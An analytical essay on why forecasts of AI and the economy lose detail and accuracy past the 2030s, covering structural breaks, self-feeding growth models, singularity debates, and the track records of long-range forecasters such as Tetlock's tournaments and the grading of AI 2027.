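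Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can be misleading about distant events because traders' money is tied up until the payout. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2045, and savings earn 4 percent a year. At the end of 2026, even a trader who is certain of winning should pay no more than about 47 cents, because that amount would grow to about $1 in savings by then. The price would suggest roughly even odds even though the trader has no doubt. A market can fix this by paying interest on deposits, and some forecasting sites avoid it by not using money.

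Paying interest doesn't help with bets on superintelligence, because the winner may not be around to collect or may have no use for the money. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, a reader who offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines accepted that such bets don't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after AGI. The reader called that view extreme. People with a milder version of it still have some reason to bet, but the more dramatic the changes they expect, the weaker that reason is.

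Forecasters also get credit sooner for near-term claims. Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from predictions about 2021 to 2025 that readers have since been able to check. The AI Futures Project regularly compares AI 2027 with events, and in 2026 it estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It then used the comparison to adjust its forecasts. At 75 percent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Forecasters can't use a prediction about 2045 this way for another two decades. Sarma and colleagues complain that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge anyone's accuracy, and forecasters in that position will naturally favour questions that resolve soon.

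The AI 2040 team also had some reason to fear putting off policymakers in its audience. In a forum thread about the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader suspected that much of it was still too "out there" to persuade politicians.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The three causes should push the horizon in different directions as time passes. Imagine a detailed forecast that someone publishes in 2029.

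| Main cause | Where the detail would stop | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on inputs | About 2033 or 2034, the end of known construction plans | New factories, power stations and data centres |
| AI taking over research | Wherever the writer expects that to happen, which could be almost at once | Changes in AI timelines |
| Habit and incentive | 2035 | The calendar |

On present evidence, the main cause seems to vary by type of publication. Official scenarios fit the calendar explanation. Epoch AI's work fits limits on inputs better, though the calendar has some influence there too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue to 2030, and lists the most credible reasons it might not: a change in how society coordinates AI development, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how companies build AI, such as automated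 research. The last of these is the threshold explanation again, but here it is a reason trends might break before 2030. Epoch AI's analysis of power at the largest data centres goes only to 2028.

In the long stories, how far the detail extends depends on when AI surpasses people. L Rudolf L's story stays detailed only while people still make the important decisions. AI 2040 is a better test, because much the same group wrote AI 2027. AI 2027 follows events month by month until AI surpasses people in 2027, then covers time more quickly. In AI 2040, governments postpone superintelligence by ten years, and the year-by-year account continues to 2040. The detail therefore extended further when the threshold came later, whereas a habit of looking five years ahead would have ended the story in 2031.

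AI 2040 is an imperfect test. It recommends a future rather than predicting one, so nobody would look foolish if its dates turned out wrong. The governments in the story also control the chip supply, so the threshold is not the only thing that changes. But the story helps show which threshold matters. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, governments stop it there, and the detail continues for several more years. It seems that a story can stay detailed after AI automates research, as long as people can keep the automated researchers from advancing too quickly.

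The ten-year delay in AI 2040 adds ten years of detail before superintelligence but very little after it. The epilogue describes rules and rights more than events. People receive shares of space that they can sell, and slavery and torture are banned, as readers discussed with the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that superintelligences would work with human governments to plan humanity's future among the stars. In the story, the AIs start an intelligence explosion in 2040, soon after people give them the final say over nuclear weapons, but Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow". He would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure of their safety.

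A funder could test more directly whether the detail runs out because nobody is rewarded for it or because it is too hard to produce. The funder could pay several teams to describe 2045, publish the results anonymously and judge them on whether the details fit together. If the teams' accounts were as specific as AI 2040's chapters on the 2030s, even for worlds with superintelligence, then a lack of reward would explain much of the gap. If the detail still ran out at the point where people stop making the decisions, then money and anonymity would not be enough to produce it.

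## What goes wrong when a model is carried past a structural break?

A forecaster can extend a trend to 2045, well past the point where narrative forecasts lose their detail, and the formula will give a number for every year. The value of those numbers depends on whether the relationships behind the old data still hold. Economists have learned a good deal about what happens when they don't.

### Why the errors persist

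Suppose an economy has grown by an average of 3 percent a year for forty years. The effects of good and bad years fade gradually, so a forecaster predicts that next year's growth will be halfway between this year's and 3 percent. This rule works well until average growth drops to 1 percent and stays there.

If we ignore random ups and downs, the forecast for the first year after the change is 3 percent and the outcome is 1 percent. That error is forgivable, since nobody saw the drop coming. The next forecast is 2 percent, halfway between 1 and 3, and the outcome is 1 percent again. Every later forecast is also one percentage point too high, even though the forecaster uses the latest figures, because the rule keeps pulling the forecast towards an average that no longer applies.

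In general, if the old average is m, the new one is n, and the rule carries forward a share k of this year's distance from the average, the lasting error is (1 − k) × (m − n). Here the error is 0.5 × 2, or one percentage point. Recalculating the average reduces the error only slowly, because after ten years at 1 percent, the average over all fifty years is still 2.6 percent.

Economists call an unexpected change in the average value of the data a location shift. Economics Observatory, a site that explains economics to the public, treats it as the basic cause of the worst forecasts. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) also attributes forecast failure to structural breaks, above all location shifts. It adds that a wrong model rarely causes forecast failure by itself. A model that leaves out something important can still get the average right because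 it was fitted to the data. Its forecasts are then too high about as often as they are too low.

A change of slope produces an error that is harder to notice at first. If output has been rising by 2 percent a year and growth falls to 1 percent, the old trend line is only 1 percent too high after a year, which is easy to mistake for noise. After ten years it is about 10 percent too high, and the gap is still widening.

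Removing the old average from the model once that average has shifted partly solves the problem, and Timberlake, a seller of statistical software, recommends it. The crudest way to do this is to assume that next year will be like this year. In the example, that forecast is wrong by two points once and then right. However, it also adds ordinary noise to every forecast. If the yearly ups and downs are unrelated, copying last year's figure doubles the variance of the errors. Even so, crude rules of this kind have often beaten elaborate economic models.

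But this remedy works only after the break appears in the data, so it can't prevent the first error, and with AI the first error may do the most harm. If automated research caused several breaks in quick succession, forecasters might not finish adjusting to one before the next arrived.

In a stable world, the average outcome given everything known today is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that this theorem and several related ones stop being relevant once unknown location shifts are possible. A forecaster can then use all the available information correctly and still be wrong in the same direction year after year.

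### When people react to the model

Some breaks happen because somebody acted on the model. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made the point in 1976. In the best-known example, unemployment in several countries tended to be lower when inflation was higher for some years after the Second World War, so a government might have hoped to reduce unemployment permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation. But the relation depended on workers and employers expecting low inflation when they agreed wages. Once they expect prices to rise faster, they build that into wages, and most of the gain in employment disappears.

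AI regulation could run into the same trouble. Suppose the computing power used to train a model has been a good guide to how dangerous the model is, so a regulator requires safety tests for models trained with more than a fixed amount. Developers then have a reason to make models trained just below that limit as capable as possible, so the rule itself makes computing power a less reliable guide to danger.

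Under the critique, a model that forecasts badly can still be a fair guide to the effects of a policy. A drop in average growth, for example, can ruin a forecast of growth without changing how much a tax cut would add to it. A planner needs to know whether they are using a model to forecast or to estimate a policy's effects.

Reflexivity, a close relative of the Lucas critique, occurs when a forecast alters what it predicts. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies and their suppliers came to plan around that pace, partly because they expected competitors to keep to it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a review which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and explains that the industry kept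 up the pace by devoting far more labour and capital to it. Moore's law therefore looks more like a target than a law of nature, though ordinary demand for faster chips would also explain much of the spending.

Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity among the limitations of AI forecasting. They also note that forecasting models based on computing power increasingly shape investment, and investment pays for the chips that supply that computing power. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could therefore help bring it about by then. An alarming forecast could instead lead governments to slow development, and would then look mistaken.

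One remedy is to make forecasts conditional, with separate answers for different policies and levels of investment. Sarma and colleagues recommend this and also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Conditional forecasts help most with decisions that people have already thought of.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Whether a change counts as a break depends partly on the model. If the household's electricity model had included the type of heating, it would have accounted for the new heat pump. Likewise, some forecasters include the automation of research in their models, so that more capable AI speeds up further AI progress. Such a model can predict dramatic change without a break, but it has a different weakness.

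Let x be the size of something that grows, such as the world economy or the ability of AI systems, and let t be time in years. A standard equation is:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which x grows. Dividing it by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is always a, and x grows exponentially. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as x grows.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by x^(1+b) and add up the time that each small increase takes. Starting from a size of x0, this gives:

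x^(−b) = x0^(−b) − a·b·t

The right side shrinks by the same amount every year. The left side is 1 divided by x^b, so when it reaches zero, x has passed every finite size. That happens at:

t* = x0^(−b) / (a·b)

With x0 = 1 and b = 1, the solution becomes x = 1/(1 − a·t), which blows up after 1/a years. That is 20 years if a is 0.05 and 25 years if a is 0.04. The table compares these two paths with exponential growth at 5 and 4 percent.

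| Years | Self-feeding, a = 0.05 | Self-feeding, a = 0.04 | Exponential, 5% | Exponential, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 20 | 4.2 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| 20 | No finite value | 5.0 | 2.65 | 2.19 |

After 19 years the two exponential paths differ by about a fifth, so a small error in measuring the growth rate matters little. The same error makes the two self-feeding paths differ nearly fivefold. Exponential and self-feeding growth are hard to tell apart early on. After three years the fast self-feeding path has reached 1.18 and 5 percent exponential growth has reached 1.16, and real data are rarely good enough to separate the two.

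Averages also become useless. A forecaster who gives the two self-feeding paths equal odds gets an average of about 12 after 19 years, which is far from both. A year later the average is infinite, even if the faster path has only one chance in a thousand. Genewein and colleagues warn that under this kind of growth, decision-makers may learn very little from a mean or median.

#### What the infinity means

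In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form to 2,000 years of world population. It predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date, which has now passed. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth had peaked by 1968, eight years after they published. The equation had described the past well, but it failed long before 2026.

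The infinity marks a point where the model must fail and is not a prediction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares it with singularities in physics, which physicists take as a sign that something missing from their equations must take over before that point.

Ord's main candidate for the missing element in AI is the time it takes to complete one loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Suppose instead that improvements arrive once a year, each adding 0.05·x² to x. After 20 years, when the continuous version has blown up, x is about 9.6. It passes 2,000 in year 25 and 200,000 in year 26, but it always stays finite. Ord proves that if the loop time is fixed, no amount of improvement per loop can produce a blow-up. A blow-up would require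 the loops to shorten towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

This is less reassuring than it may sound, since a planner would struggle to prepare for a 200,000-fold increase even if it didn't continue to infinity. Ord finds a sequence of four phases plausible: steady exponential growth at human speed, acceleration while AI shortens the loop, a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and a plateau. A curve fitted to any of the first three phases would give a wrong forecast for the next.

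A trend can also go to infinity because of how progress is measured. If an AI system's average time between mistakes heads towards infinity, its success rate approaches 100 percent. Ord says that METR's measure of task length behaves somewhat like this. An infinite value would mean that AI did tasks of the kind in METR's test with perfect reliability, but the AI might still lack other skills, such as continuing to learn.

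*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formal test for whether an acceleration is self-sustaining or temporary. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate must keep rising, by at least some fixed proportion relative to ability, as ability increases without limit. Evidence can't settle whether an acceleration meets this condition, because observers only ever see a finite stretch of the curve. Ord reaches the same conclusion.

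### Two forecasts from deep history

The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher David Roodman both tried to learn about the next break from thousands of years of economic growth, but they disagreed about what the earlier breaks were.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had worked them out from population figures, since consumption per person was roughly constant for most of that time. Hanson modelled the record as three periods of exponential growth, with a formula that lets one give way to the next either suddenly or gradually. For comparison, Hanson added the earlier growth of animal brains. The revision of May 2000 gives these doubling times:

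| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times |

If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three, the world economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought the change might well come within a century, though his sample dates ran from 1976 to 2120, depending on which feature of past modes repeats. In the abstract of the later version, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

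Hanson's model missed the historical figures by an average of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best self-feeding curve. In a harder test, Hanson used only the data up to 1900 to forecast growth by 2000. Output grew 37-fold, but the preferred model gave 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. A simpler sum of four exponentials gave 35-fold. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

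The main objection is that three speed-ups are very few, and one of them compares an economy with the size of brains. The forecast of a doubling time in weeks also starts from a 6.3-year doubling time for industry, which now looks too short. Hanson's formula averages the growth rates of the old and new modes at the midpoint of a transition, which gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years around 2020. But by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double up to 2019.

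*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical version of Roodman's analysis, fits a single relation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at about $74 trillion.

The model is related to the self-feeding equation, with random shocks added at every moment to represent events such as plagues and wars. Roodman estimated b at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Because of the shocks, the same model can produce many different histories. In one simulation growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

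Roodman hoped that the randomness in the model would make an infinite economy possible rather than inevitable. But starting from the 2019 level, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side, and a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever comes. Roodman doesn't believe the economy will become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could surge or collapse.

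The biggest problem is that the record already seems to contain a break. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and forecasting the next figure. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of simulations, while the last four figures, all since 1990, were low relative to the simulations. Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Roodman, gives a likely reason for the slowdown in a summary. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, richer families had fewer children, and since about 1900 growth has stayed roughly constant.

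Roodman's curve extends a feedback loop that stopped working more than a century ago. AI could restart it, with chips doing the work extra people used to do, and Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of another explosion. But then the case for an explosion rests mostly on beliefs about AI, and the 12,000 years of data add less support than the curve's good fit suggests.

The projected dates also depend on which period the data come from. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* projects similar growth from different periods of history. With data from about 0 to 500 CE, growth becomes infinite somewhere between 1700 and 2000. With data from 500 to 1000 CE, this happens around 2100, and with data from 1300 to 1950, in the late twentieth century.

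Steady growth is not a safe assumption. Roodman points out that textbook models produce it only because economists assume that technology or labour grows at a fixed rate. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) disputes even the exponential form, finding that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. The difference is small at first, but over fifty years 2 percent growth multiplies productivity by 2.7, while adding 2 percent of the starting level each year only doubles it.

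### Does the acceleration have to last?

Thorstad thinks that proponents of the singularity hypothesis assume far too much about growth. They expect self-improving AI to get better at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A short burst of acceleration would not be enough for that, so Thorstad asks for strong evidence that the acceleration would last, and finds the published arguments too weak.

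One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in America in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Another is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instant and the rest can't be sped up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits matter too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

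The argument from ideas getting harder to find is weaker than it looks, because a growing workforce of AI systems could make up for the added difficulty, as in the loop Chan and colleagues describe. In the standard model Ord sets out, b equals λ − β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from a larger research workforce and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The dispute is about how large λ and β are and whether they would stay the same after AI took over the research.

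Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather forecasting. For chess and Go, this depends on the scale. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord points out is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. Chess programs whose Elo ratings rise linearly are improving exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so the chess record is weak evidence for either side.

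The bottleneck argument is stronger, but it is compatible with a great deal of change. A tenfold speed-up that lasted two years would deliver twenty years of progress at the old pace, even if research then returned to normal. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to the sceptics in a similar way in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

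One reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's work objected that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would share blind spots, so they would achieve less than a thousand different people. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring a thousand people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Nobody has been able to test this at the relevant scale. If the objection is right, λ is lower than Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume, and both versions of the hypothesis are weaker, especially the strong one.

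For planning, it helps to distinguish accelerating growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, in which the rate has jumped to a higher level. Thorstad's criticisms mostly concern accelerating growth, but accelerated growth is enough to ruin a forecast, because a jump in the average growth rate is a location shift like the one in the opening example. Thorstad draws a comparison with world population, whose growth did slow, but only after the population had risen from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A city that had planned its water supply in 1900 for slow growth would have run short long before growth began to slow.

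### Outcomes missing from the list

Roodman notes in a footnote that the simulations allow for random events and for imprecise estimates of the model's numbers, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ probability therefore assumes that the structure is right. Roodman also built a related model in which growth uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse. Widening the range around 2047 to fifty years either side would not have shown that a collapse was possible.

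Uncertainty is manageable, even with a wide probability distribution, if the possible outcomes are known. A fire insurer can't say which houses will burn next year, or exactly how many, but knows what a fire is and roughly what it costs. By contrast, many insurers who sold general liability policies to American manufacturers in the 1940s had to pay decades later for asbestos disease, a kind of claim they had mostly not priced. Better estimates of the risks they knew about would not have helped.

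Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research are mostly of the first kind, because people have a fair idea of the event even though they disagree by years or decades about the date. Questions about how people will live and govern themselves after superintelligence are much closer to the second. A forecaster can reserve 20 percent, for example, for "something else", which keeps the named outcomes from adding up to certainty. But past data give no good reason to choose 20 percent over 60, and nobody can write a contingency plan for "something else". Some decision rules need no probabilities, but most of those still start from a list of possible futures.

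## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

We can judge how much to trust a forecast of 2045 by checking how earlier forecasts that looked equally far ahead turned out, but many of those forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains that old forecasts were often vague and rarely came with probabilities. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

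People can disagree about whether even a precise forecast was right. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, and the graders treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 who would have jobs in 1990 at 55.2 percent. The true figure was 58.5 percent, but the graders marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Open Philanthropy thought it more reasonable to call the forecast nearly correct, and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

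Famous examples are worse evidence, because people choose them to make a point. In a 2024 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, the economist William Nordhaus recommends that long-term forecasters read *Looking Backward*, Edward Bellamy's nineteenth-century novel about Boston in the year 2000. Bellamy imagined complete equality and nationally owned industry producing an abundance of nineteenth-century goods. Nordhaus calls the economic fantasies "basically all wrong". A utopian novel is hardly a fair sample of forecasting, but this one shows how a writer can imagine a change in who owns industry and almost no change in what it makes.

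### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant, and nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career.

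Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and four other people therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. He found that 54 percent of AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists,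 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. So the tendency to predict AI in about twenty years seems real, though the data are sparse and the tendency is much stronger in some groups than in others.

The database also over-represents people who expected AI soon, since they had more reason to publish. According to a quick comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, surveys give dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people. In a 1973 survey described by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, the most common answer for adult-level machine intelligence was "more than 50 years", which was correct on most definitions.

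In 2016 Open Philanthropy noted that the median forecast date had been getting later by about one year every year. Forecasts have since moved closer. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away is therefore not a good reason to dismiss current forecasts, although the newer dates could also be wrong.

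Armstrong and Sotala thought people can predict the results of steady work much better than they can predict new insights. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they guessed was probably not close. Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Claude, in November 2026, fourteen years after they wrote.

### How accuracy falls with distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected better evidence by asking precise questions, recording probabilities and waiting to see what happened. His first large project covered political and economic forecasts, mostly one to five years ahead. He later wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which many people took to mean that accuracy had collapsed by then.

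The scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces show a smaller decline. On Tetlock's scale, experts predicted roughly 16 percent of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and roughly 13 percent over longer periods, usually three to five years. Their stated probabilities typically differed from how often events happened by about 15 percentage points in the short term and 16 in the long term. Experts were not very accurate over either period, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

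The term "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, whose questions were mostly about events only one to six months away. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely side of a yes-or-no question. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that point, and about as well as they did four months before closing. This is unlikely to be luck, because the best forecasters also scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded and spent more time revising their forecasts, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

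AI systems now have this short-range skill too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system outranks superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison, saying that AI has not matched the company's superforecasters in its client work, though the sample is small.

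Forecasting AI is difficult even one year ahead. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own forecasts, made between 2018 and 2025, and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals don't show how bold the forecasts were, so they aren't enough to judge whether the record is good.

### Forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked a few questions about the next 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The last outcomes weren't known until 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

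The main measure is the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The table includes a "base rate" forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this forecaster is a demanding standard.

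| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts did well even over 25 years. On average they gave a 72 percent chance to changes that happened in that time and 9 percent to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than other forecasters, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

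This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, but it is narrow. Only three countries in the nuclear results changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and India had already exploded a device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that this biased the test in the forecasters' favor. The forecasters also worked under poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero.

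A good record can mislead, because forecasters who give a catastrophe a low probability will look better than those who give it a higher one until it happens. In the 1997 group, the nuclear experts gave a 5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used by 2007, the experts' average score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

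### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people with good short-term forecasting records also have distinctive views about humanity's long-term survival. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its four-month exercise, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and debated them in four stages. The organisers rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

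By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
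| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer on all four, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, but they are also the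 most likely to fail at a structural break.

After months of debate, the AI experts still thought human extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did. Nobody has fully explained this gap. Part of the reason may be that superforecasters usually start with how often something has happened before, which for human extinction is never, while AI experts are more likely to start with what the technology might become able to do. Neither side could point to an event that would settle the disagreement soon.

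The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. A planner who followed only the best short-term forecasters would therefore still not know whether to expect high or low risk.

### Scoring two detailed AI stories

Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* is the best-known detailed AI forecast whose final year has arrived. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The story was right about the order in which the technology would develop and nearly right about the dates. Before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo predicted models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of AI agents that check one another's work, and useful AI assistants in 2026. He also predicted the American restrictions on chip sales to China,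 but for 2024 instead of 2022.

He was much less accurate about society and industry. In the story, AI propaganda splits the internet into separate systems for different ideologies, which hasn't happened. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage, but they came late and the shortage got worse. He thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. He also expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, but there are more than a billion.

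This is an impressive result for a story that most readers in 2021 would have found far-fetched, though Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. Collier probably wouldn't have interviewed the writer of a 2021 story that had turned out badly wrong, so this story's success is weaker evidence about detailed stories in general than about Kokotajlo.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored AI 2027 more formally in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes bugs in real software. The story had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion. The story's leading company was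 three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group estimated the real lead at two months or less. Most of the descriptive claims held up, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to attract ordinary users.

The 65 percent figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The group averaged by category. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was a third behind the graph originally published with AI 2027, but that graph contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of the corrected curve, which rises more slowly.

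The AI Futures Project thinks its score for how much AI speeds up research is arguably too harsh. The group had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, so real progress during the year only brought it up to about where the story had started. The group is grading its own work, but it published the individual predictions and results in a spreadsheet for others to check.

Later in 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the overall estimate to 70–90 percent. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, revenue had moved further ahead of the story, and company valuations, which had been lagging, were about on trend.

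### Forecasts of a world nobody has seen

These grades don't cover the most important events in AI 2027, the intelligence explosion and the choice between the story's two endings, which come in 2027 or later. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 looks ahead fewer years than the 2021 story but includes more technological changes, which should make it harder to get right. The 2021 story's success is a reason to take AI 2027 seriously, but someone who foresaw chatbots and agents may not be able to foresee what superintelligent systems would do or how governments would respond to them.

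No one has yet been able to score a forecast about society after AGI. Some executives say AGI arrived in 2026, but even if they are right, it is too early to check claims about the society that follows. The nuclear forecasts succeeded in a field where experts knew a good deal about how a country builds a bomb and which countries were trying, but forecasters have no past cases of a society living with superintelligence.

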